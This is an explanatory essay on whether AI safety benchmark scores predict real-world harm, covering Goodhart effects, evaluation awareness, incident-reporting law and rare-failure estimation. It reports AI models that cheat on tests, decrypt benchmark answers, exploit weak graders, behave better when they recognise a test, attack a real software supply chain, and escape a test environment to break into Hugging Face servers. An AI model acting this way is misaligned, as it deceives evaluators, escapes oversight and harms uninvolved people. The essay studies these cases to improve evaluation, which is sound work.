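The existing evidence leans towards several factors underlying safety scores, rather than one. Wang and colleagues found that, after allowing for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which also concerns harmful requests, but at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. With only 19 models, the size of the gap between those correlations is uncertain, but a single strong factor would not produce this pattern.

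### The case for one number

A company still has to decide whether to release a model, and a hospital that needs a chatbot still has to choose one. Anyone who compares models on 20 behaviours and picks one has weighed the behaviours against each other, even without writing the weights down. Publishing the formula for a single score at least lets others see the weights and object to them. Leike calls the automated audit score "very imperfect" but the best alignment metric available, and says it has been useful in guiding Anthropic's work.

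Combining tests can also reduce random error. If k tests measure the same quality and correlate with each other at r, the reliability of their average is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If five tests correlate with each other at 0.3, their average has a reliability of 0.68. This supports averaging several tests of the same behaviour, but not combining tests of refusals, bias and privacy. Desai and colleagues found that many correlations between safety benchmarks, even those under the same label, were near zero or negative. Averaging such tests adds little or no reliability.

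A composite score can predict outcomes well, as the side-crash ratings did. Nobody has shown that a composite AI safety score does, so its weights are still judgements about what matters rather than estimates of what predicts harm.

Publishing the score for each part beside the total preserves much of the information that the total hides. If one model is better on every part, it ranks first whatever the weights. If not, the publisher can report the weight at which the order changes, such as the 12.5 in the example, and readers can decide whether their own weight would be higher or lower. A separate limit on severe failures would prevent good results on mild failures from offsetting them. Under a limit of five severe failures per 100,000 replies, Model A would fail however few facts it invented.

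An AI company with 20 test results and no fixed formula for combining them can pick the most flattering, just as an advertiser can with several copy-test scores. It can't do this if it publishes the formula's weights and limits before it tests the model.

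## Does a score keep its meaning once models are trained towards it or recognise the test?

Publishing a benchmark's formula in advance stops a company from picking its most flattering result afterwards, but it also gives developers a target. A benchmark that predicted behaviour well when researchers checked it may predict badly after developers have spent a year trying to raise their scores. Models can also recognise many tests, so a score may reflect only how a model behaves during tests, even if nobody tried to raise it.

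### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments rely on them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, all of which can affect a safety benchmark.

Selection on noise requires no dishonesty. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would reply acceptably to 90 percent of harmful prompts, and tests each version on 200 prompts drawn at random. The scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of

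√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 94 percent. The developer releases that version and reports that failures have fallen from 10 percent to 6, but on new prompts it fails 10 percent of the time, like the other 19.

If the versions really do differ, choosing the highest scorer helps, though by less than the scores suggest. The best estimate of a version's true quality is

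average score + reliability × (its score − average score)

If a benchmark's reliability is 0.5, a version chosen because it scored six points above average is probably only about three points better than average. Testing it again on fresh prompts removes this overestimate.

The second mechanism is pushing a score beyond the range that researchers studied. Suppose that, among models that refuse 60 to 90 percent of a benchmark's prompts, those that refuse more contribute to less harm. A developer then trains a model to refuse 99.9 percent. To gain the last few points, the model has to refuse ambiguous requests too, such as a parent's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. Some of those parents may get worse advice elsewhere. The earlier data included no model this cautious, so they could not show whether harm would keep falling.

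A developer may also change something that is correlated with safety but does not cause it. Models that recognise distress often give the number of a crisis line, so a benchmark might count replies that include one. Adding the number to every reply would raise the score without making the model better at recognising distress. The heart drugs in the CAST trial likewise suppressed a warning sign without reducing the risk to patients.

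The fourth mechanism is deliberate gaming. David Ogilvy's partner, for example, proposed using a gorilla to get a high recall score. A developer who has a benchmark's prompts could train a model to refuse those prompts but still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. Developers can also do this by accident if the prompts are on the web and end up in the training data.

### Public scores and hidden tasks

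A competition for AI agents offers some evidence of how well public scores hold up, though it tested ability at industrial maintenance, such as diagnosing faults in a chiller, rather than safety. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered. All of them had to use the same language model and competed by improving either its planning instructions or the software that carried out the plans.

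Teams could submit many attempts and see their scores on 11 public tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best public attempt on 11 hidden tasks, which involved types of equipment not in the public set.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

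The correlation of −0.13 therefore rests on 13 teams, not 149. The retrospective concludes that public standing does not predict hidden performance, but 13 teams are too few to establish that. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same IBM-led group, puts the 95 percent confidence interval at roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result "suggestive only".

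Each of the 11 tasks is worth about nine points, so luck matters a great deal. The public leader in execution fell from eight tasks (72.73) to five (45.45), while two other teams rose from five to seven. A team that can do 55 percent of such tasks has a standard error of 15 points on any set of 11. The 13 teams may have been about equally good, in which case no public score could have predicted their order.

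In planning, the public ranking had some predictive value, but the average score fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. Selecting each team's luckiest attempt, tailoring the instructions to the public tasks or setting harder hidden tasks would each produce a fall like this. Selection is probably not the whole explanation, because the organisers selected execution attempts in the same way and those scores fell by only 1.4 points.

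*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents by how well their results carry over to new tasks, which it calls "predictive validity". Its three tests, in increasing order of difficulty, use held-back tasks of the same kind, tasks from a different category, and the original tasks reworded or surrounded by irrelevant detail. The paper commits to declaring its position refuted if rankings on old and new tasks usually correlate at 0.85 or more. However, all three tests measure behaviour under test conditions, so an agent could pass them and behave differently at work.

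A model can also find a benchmark's answers by itself. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes a more extreme case in which its staff mistakenly set an impossible cybersecurity task. The model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems from outside, which triggered a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of such attempts as minimums because its monitor may miss some.

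These are all tests of ability, where cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. The equivalent on a safety benchmark would be for a model to recognise the test and behave better than it usually does.

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests in their work on deployment simulation, which regenerates replies in real past conversations. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of each conversation and asked whether it was a test or ordinary use. They also searched the tested model's private reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or judge its work.

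| Source of the conversation | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

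Two of OpenAI's private tests had similar detection rates, and the lowest rate for any test was 98.9 percent, so keeping these tests private did not make them hard to recognise. The detector mostly relied on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the users were mostly testing ChatGPT informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

As an extreme example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the conversations it classifies as real and in none that it classifies as tests. With the detector's error rates, it would misbehave in at most 1 in 9,000 test conversations but about 1 in 106 real ones, so the benchmark would understate the rate of misbehaviour in real conversations by a factor of at least 85.

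But the detector answered a direct question that a model may never consider during a task. In the tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly pursues its own aims, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in about a quarter of cases, although the detector recognised nearly all of them as tests.

Newer models more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the 26.8 percent for GPT-5.2, because the tests were different and considering a possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true.

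### Does it then act differently?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, distorts a score only if it changes what the model does. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The size and direction of the effect vary considerably between studies.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give more direct evidence of how awareness affects behaviour than counts of how often the model mentions a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. In one, Anthropic identified internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them associated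 with content that seemed fake or suspicious. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn would expect this result if awareness had been improving the model's behaviour, though suppressing a feature may have other effects too. The experiment also suggests that training a model to be safer can make it more alert to signs of a test.

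OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have expected more trouble than occurred.

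Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially. Naming the wrong objective changed the results in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. For instance, an agent that believes it is in a test of speed might ignore a warning it would follow in real use.

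This may help explain a result that at first seems to conflict with it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The line mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark, so it may have worked by revealing the objective. peralice had chosen the most telling case from earlier work and called the findings very tentative.

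Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flawed scoring rule in an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the low score mostly reflects how easily Fable 5.2 recognises environments like those in the benchmark.

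Anthropic has tried to count how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Its investigators examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked test awareness to a specific action in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had said little or nothing about whether these actions made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit score up or down.

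Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is artificial. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes everything as a simulation in its reasoning.

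Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because better training and greater awareness of the test would produce the same improvement in the score. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better.

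Advertising researchers did not have to worry that a commercial would recognise a test. A copywriter could write for the recall test, but viewers in the test saw the same film that ran in the campaign. Burke and ARS hid the test's purpose from viewers, who could have recognised it, whereas AI developers have to hide the test from the model itself.

### How often a benchmark needs validating again

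In medicine, a proxy can remain useful for years. The time before colorectal cancer progresses did, until doctors gained new treatments to use after progression. Findings about AI models can become outdated much faster. peralice published evidence that models often keep cheating when a test is obvious, and Fable 5.2 contradicted it within four days.

Developers should repeat the validation after each model release, using recent traffic, because an annual check would miss too much. Williams and colleagues found that typical behaviours in ChatGPT traffic varied more from week to week than between models, but that the behaviours that varied most did so mainly between models. Developers should also repeat the validation whenever they train on a benchmark or something close to it, change its grader, or give the model new tools, since any of these can change how the score relates to the outcome.

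Before release, a developer can write new prompts to the same specification and see whether the score falls, which would suggest overfitting to the old ones. It can also tell the model the test's objective, correctly in some runs and wrongly in others, and see how much the results change. OpenAI recommends that reports on outside evaluations explain how the evaluators checked for shortcuts in the scoring and for refusals that obscure the result. These checks can reveal that a score has become unreliable, but only a comparison with real use can show that it still predicts real-world outcomes.

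That comparison takes time to become conclusive. Suppose a benchmark that used to predict the direction of a change correctly 80 percent of the time now does so only 50 percent of the time. If a developer treats eight or fewer correct predictions out of 14 as a warning, it will detect the decline 79 percent of the time. If accuracy were still 80 percent, the same rule would raise a false alarm 4 percent of the time. OpenAI's study had only 13 large changes, from three new models. At that pace, a benchmark could stop predicting the direction of changes and remain in use for three releases before the evidence was clear.

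OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its agent safety tests and real use. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it has also agreed to let an outside research group work in its offices for six weeks and review how well its alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. A single review can cover the current tests and models, but the next model will need its own comparison. Until that comparison is done, the benchmark counts as "not yet tested" for the new model, even if it predicted the previous model's behaviour well.

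## Where does the comparison with consumer sales break down?

Advertisers tested whether a copy test was valid by comparing its scores with sales. AI developers have no single comparable outcome, and most of those they might use are harder to define, record or obtain. But sales were never an easy standard to use, and AI developers have some advantages that advertisers lacked.

### Sales were noisy too

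As Wright pointed out, one advertisement usually changes sales too little to stand out from random fluctuations. A made-up split-cable test shows the size of the problem. Suppose households buy a brand once on average in six months, with a standard deviation of two purchases, because most buy none and a few buy a lot. With 1,000 households on each cable, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is

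1.96 × 2 × √(2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.18 purchases

or 18 percent of average sales. The test could easily miss a commercial that raised sales by 5 percent. Cutting the margin to 2 percent would take about 77,000 households on each cable. AI developers who put off validation until they have an outcome measure as clean as sales would be waiting for something that advertisers never had.

### Defining and recording harm

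People who disagree about a commercial can still agree on how many boxes of detergent a shop sold, even if they argue about whether to count four weeks or a year of sales. Harm has no such unit, which makes safety benchmarks harder to validate. Li and colleagues note that 94 percent of the safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review disclosed uncertainty about their labels, and that designers often dealt with it by excluding borderline cases. Excluding them makes a benchmark more reliable, but users still send borderline requests after release, and the score doesn't measure how a model handles them. Ideas of harm also change. Li and colleagues cite work showing that the forms and targets of hate speech change faster than a fixed set of prompts can cover.

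Developers can avoid part of this problem by validating each benchmark against one narrow outcome where people mostly agree on what to count, such as money lost to fraud or computer systems broken into.

Cases of AI harm are harder to find than sales. A till records every sale and the brand, but someone who loses money to a scam may never report it, and usually can't tell whether a model wrote the message, or which one. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

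Even a developer can be slow to trace harm to its own model. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Ordinary fraud leaves much less evidence than this case, in which a technology company noticed the break-in and OpenAI had records of the test.

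Unreported harm can put models in the wrong order when reporting rates differ between them. If people report one harm in 50 for every model, the counts are far too low but the order is still right. But if model A causes 1,000 harms and model B causes 500, and people report 1 percent of A's and 4 percent of B's because journalists follow B more closely, the record will show 10 harms for A and 20 for B.

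Model behaviour is easier to record than harm, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep transcripts. The developer does not get these transcripts when people download a model's weights and run it on their own computers.

### Experiments on the public

Advertisers could run split-cable tests because neither commercial was dangerous, but nobody could justify giving half a city a model suspected of helping people build weapons. To study severe harms, researchers therefore have to compare models that companies released for their own reasons, to different users and with different safeguards, which makes it harder to tell what caused any difference in harm. They can run a randomised trial with harmless materials, as Hong and colleagues did in Boston, but success at a harmless task is still a proxy for real-world harm.

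Developers can run randomised experiments on milder failures more easily than advertisers could on sales, because they can assign users to two versions of a model in software, without needing a second cable or a panel of people keeping diaries. If both versions have passed the same tests and the developer would have released either, splitting users between them exposes the public to no more expected risk than picking one at random. OpenAI ran such a comparison before its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but measured whether users liked the replies. A developer could use the same design to measure how often each version gives harmful replies.

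### Determined misusers and added filters

Viewers may ignore a commercial, but they don't usually work to defeat it. Someone who wants help with a crime may reword the request until a model gives in. If a model refuses 99 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

For a model that refuses 99.9 percent, the chance is about 0.10. The two refusal rates look almost identical in a table, but a persistent misuser would get very different results. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse every wording of one request and comply with the first clever wording of another. Misusers also share the wordings that work, so harm can rise after release even if the model does not change. All this makes outcomes harder to forecast from a fixed set of prompts.

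Filters and monitoring further complicate the comparison, because many benchmarks test only the model, while the public uses a product that includes these safeguards. Suppose model A helps with 8 percent of harmful requests, and its product's filter blocks 95 percent of that help. Model B helps with only 4 percent, but its filter blocks 80 percent. Users then get help with 0.4 percent of harmful requests to A and 0.8 percent of those to B, so A's product is safer even though A scores worse on the benchmark.

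Sales also depended on more than the commercial, but split-cable tests controlled for this by comparing two groups of households with the same shops and prices. AI developers can reduce the problem by testing the model with and without its filters and recording which filters were running when they collected the outcomes. If a forecast is wrong, they can then at least find out which part of the product was responsible.

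### When one mistake costs more than the other

A manager who chooses the weaker of two commercials wastes part of a budget, and the loss is similar whichever commercial it was. A developer who holds back a safe model loses revenue and deprives users of its help. A developer who releases a dangerous one may cause harm that nobody can undo. To keep expected costs as low as possible, the developer should hold a model back when

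probability that it is dangerous > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed danger. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a missed danger costs 99 times as much, it is 1 percent.

The share of correct verdicts is therefore a poor way to judge a safety test. In this made-up example, a developer runs two tests on the same 100 models, four of which are dangerous.

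| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, out of 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged, out of 96 | 20 | 1 |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 97% |
| Total cost if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | 20 | 3 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 times as much | 20 | 101 |

Test Y is right far more often than test X, but X is the better test when a missed danger does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

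Missing a dangerous model does more harm than flagging a safe one, so the most important figure is the share of dangerous models that a test misses. This makes validation harder, because a developer may have few dangerous models, or none, from which to calculate that share. But because misses do more harm, a benchmark that often exaggerates danger may still be worth using if it rarely understates it. A test that flagged every model, however, would miss nothing and would not help a developer decide which models to release.

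### Repeating the test and sampling real use

A viewer can see a commercial for the first time only once, so every new copy test needed new viewers. A developer can send the same conversation to a model thousands of times, or to both an old model and a new one, so differences between users don't affect the comparison.

How much the repetition helps depends on whether the model fails at random or on particular prompts. The hypothetical benchmark at the start had 200 prompts, and the model failed 16 of them. If every prompt has the same 8 percent chance of failure, running each one 1,000 times cuts the margin of error from 3.8 percentage points to 0.12. But if the same 16 prompts fail every time, the margin for other prompts of the same sort stays at 3.8 points, and the designer needs more prompts to reduce it.

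Production transcripts are an even bigger advantage. Burke interviewed about 200 viewers of each programme, whereas OpenAI's deployment study used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. In a sample that large, a behaviour that occurs in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 111 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 19 percent. Among 200 viewers, Burke would almost certainly have found no examples of anything so rare. Both advantages make it easier to check forecasts of what a model will do, but they help much less with forecasts of harm, because transcripts rarely show what users did after closing the chat.

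### Who holds the outcome data

Information Resources sold the BehaviorScan tests but did not make the advertised products. An advertiser could therefore check a copy-testing firm's claims against another company's sales figures, and Lodish and colleagues could analyse tests from many brands. The separation was incomplete, since Burke owned both a recall test and AdTel, a split-cable company. There is far less separation in AI, where the developer usually holds the outcome data, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, so independent validation is much harder.

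Developers cannot publish private conversations, but households in sales panels had agreed to let researchers record their purchases. An independent body could set up a similar panel by paying people to share their AI conversations. This would help researchers study common failures, but people planning a crime would presumably not join.

### What the European Union requires

Governments could obtain outcome data that companies do not publish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power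 to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The details are in a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers may rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. The code's section on severe risks, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for rigorous evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results are calibrated well enough to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".

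Companies can meet the code's apparent demand for validation with much weaker evidence. They may show external validity by, for example, documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions and how varied it is. The code's examples do not include comparing results with what happened after release. Burke could have met a similar standard for Day-After-Recall without looking at sales, by documenting that people watched the commercials at home during ordinary programmes.

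Other parts of the chapter come closer to requiring predictive validity. Companies must monitor their models after release and update their risk reports if new developments materially undermine the external validity of their evaluations. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can't know how accurate its past assessments were unless it has compared them with outcomes.

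Under the code, independent evaluators also get free access to a company's most capable released models, to versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' reasoning where available, but not to users' conversations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

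The code's incident reports would be more useful for validation. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The report includes the model's name, and the final version must also include the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm and any related pattern of near misses. A researcher with that information could check whether the company's tests had covered the problem, but the reports go to regulators under confidentiality rules.

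OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The Commission apparently did not yet have a full count.

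### What California requires

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the statute's text on the legal database CounselStack. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

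The threshold for reporting is high. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) lists death or bodily injury caused by theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a "catastrophic risk". A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

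About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

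Even when an incident qualifies, the law gives outsiders little they can use to validate a benchmark. An incident report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report, but only with anonymised, aggregated information. Researchers can't compare an incident with a model's scores if they don't know which model was involved.

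According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. The Office itself could therefore compare forecasts with some outcomes, though incidents that meet the threshold should be very rare. The forecasts may also vary in quality because, according to the Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose about how they assess and manage such risks.

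*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, supports SB 53's approach as a first step. It says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The report also credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so weaknesses in the law's reporting rules could spread.

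### What incident databases can supply

Public incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, often from news stories. They are most useful for finding what a benchmark has left out. For example, if a database includes reports of people whose delusions grew over weeks of conversation, a benchmark made up of single prompts doesn't test for that kind of harm. One well-documented case can also disprove a claim that something never happens, and the report may contain enough detail for researchers to recreate the case. The EU code tells companies to consult such databases when they look for risks and incidents.

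Incident databases cannot give a rate of harm, because they count incidents but not uses. Suppose one lists 30 incidents for a chatbot with 500 million users and 10 for a chatbot with 50 million. The second has fewer incidents but more than three times as many per user. Even that comparison assumes that people use the two products in similar ways and report problems equally often. A rise in entries from one year to the next could mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

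Researchers can make a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing by comparing two databases. If one lists 60 incidents, another lists 40 and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

although the databases contain only 88 different incidents between them. The method assumes that appearing in one database makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. Two databases that draw on the same news stories would overlap too much, which would make the estimate too low, and neither would include the frauds that no victim ever traced to a model.

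## How can a test be checked when the harm is rare or must never happen?

Developers can't use incident reports to validate a test for a harm that has not happened yet. They can instead run a model many times before release and look for failures. If they find none, the remaining uncertainty depends on how many times they ran it.

Suppose every conversation has the same chance p of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

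p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

A perfect score on a benchmark of 200 prompts is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 1.5 percent. Yu and colleagues point out that safety engineers in other industries set a target probability for dangerous failures. A developer whose target was one failure in 10 million conversations would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to show it had met that target. If one failure appeared, the total needed would rise to about 47 million.

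Such a low rate still matters because people use these models so much. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of queries to language models in the billions per day. At one failure in 10 million, a billion queries a day would produce about 100 failures a day. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that rare. The chance of seeing even one is just under 10 percent.

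A large company could perhaps generate 30 million conversations, but it would also have to grade them. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, people will have to read 300 false alarms. If it misses half of all real failures, the developer needs 60 million conversations. The conversations also have to resemble what people will send after release, or the bound won't apply to real use. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that replace some of the missing data with assumptions.

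### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A prompt that gets a refusal the first time may get a harmful reply on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. They estimate the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, then see how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. They fit the relation

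log(1 / p) = c × n^(−k)

where p is the probability for the worst of n prompts. The constants c and k come from the ten worst prompts in the test. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks log(1/p) by the same proportion. In this made-up example, it shrinks by a third.

| Number of prompts | log₁₀(1/p) | Chance that the worst prompt works | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
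| 100 | 6.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. The forecast still gives the developer warning that, among 100,000 prompts, at least one would probably cause a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous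 error. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts was too low 72 percent of the time.

Most of these forecasts were for the probability of a single harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any replies. A smaller experiment used real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

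The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same source as the prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where this assumption fails, such as when determined misusers reword their requests. Their forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the relation may not hold that far.

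### Oversampling the risky cases

A developer can also focus more of its testing on the conversations where it expects failures. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for future versions of deployment simulation, in which the developer would sample risky conversations more often than they occur in real use, then correct for the imbalance.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about weapons. The model fails in one in 10,000 of these and never in any other, so its overall failure rate is one in 10 million. A random sample of 1 million conversations would include about 1,000 on weapons and probably no failures. If the developer instead takes 500,000 conversations about weapons and 500,000 others, it will see about 50 failures. Dividing the failure rate in the weapons group by 1,000 gives an estimate of the overall rate, with a margin of error of about 28 percent.

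However, the model may also fail in the other conversations. Finding no failures in 500,000 of them leaves an upper bound of 6 per million, which is 60 times the estimated overall rate. The estimate is reliable only if nearly all failures occur in the group that the developer thought was risky. Williams and colleagues add that old conversations may not reveal dangers that come with a new model's new abilities.

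Angell and colleagues oversample harmful replies instead of risky prompts. They make an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. They then collect replies from the unsafe version and give each harmful one a weight, according to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated rate = (1 / k) × Σ h × (probability under original model / probability under unsafe version)

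k is the number of replies, and h is 1 for a reply that the grader calls harmful and 0 for any other. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and each of those replies is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 500 replies will include about 50 harmful ones, and the estimated rate for the original model is about one in 10,000. If the developer had sampled the original model 500 times instead, it would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful replies.

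Angell and colleagues tried this on five fairly small models with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it made 10,000 attempts at each request, it answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once. The weighted estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

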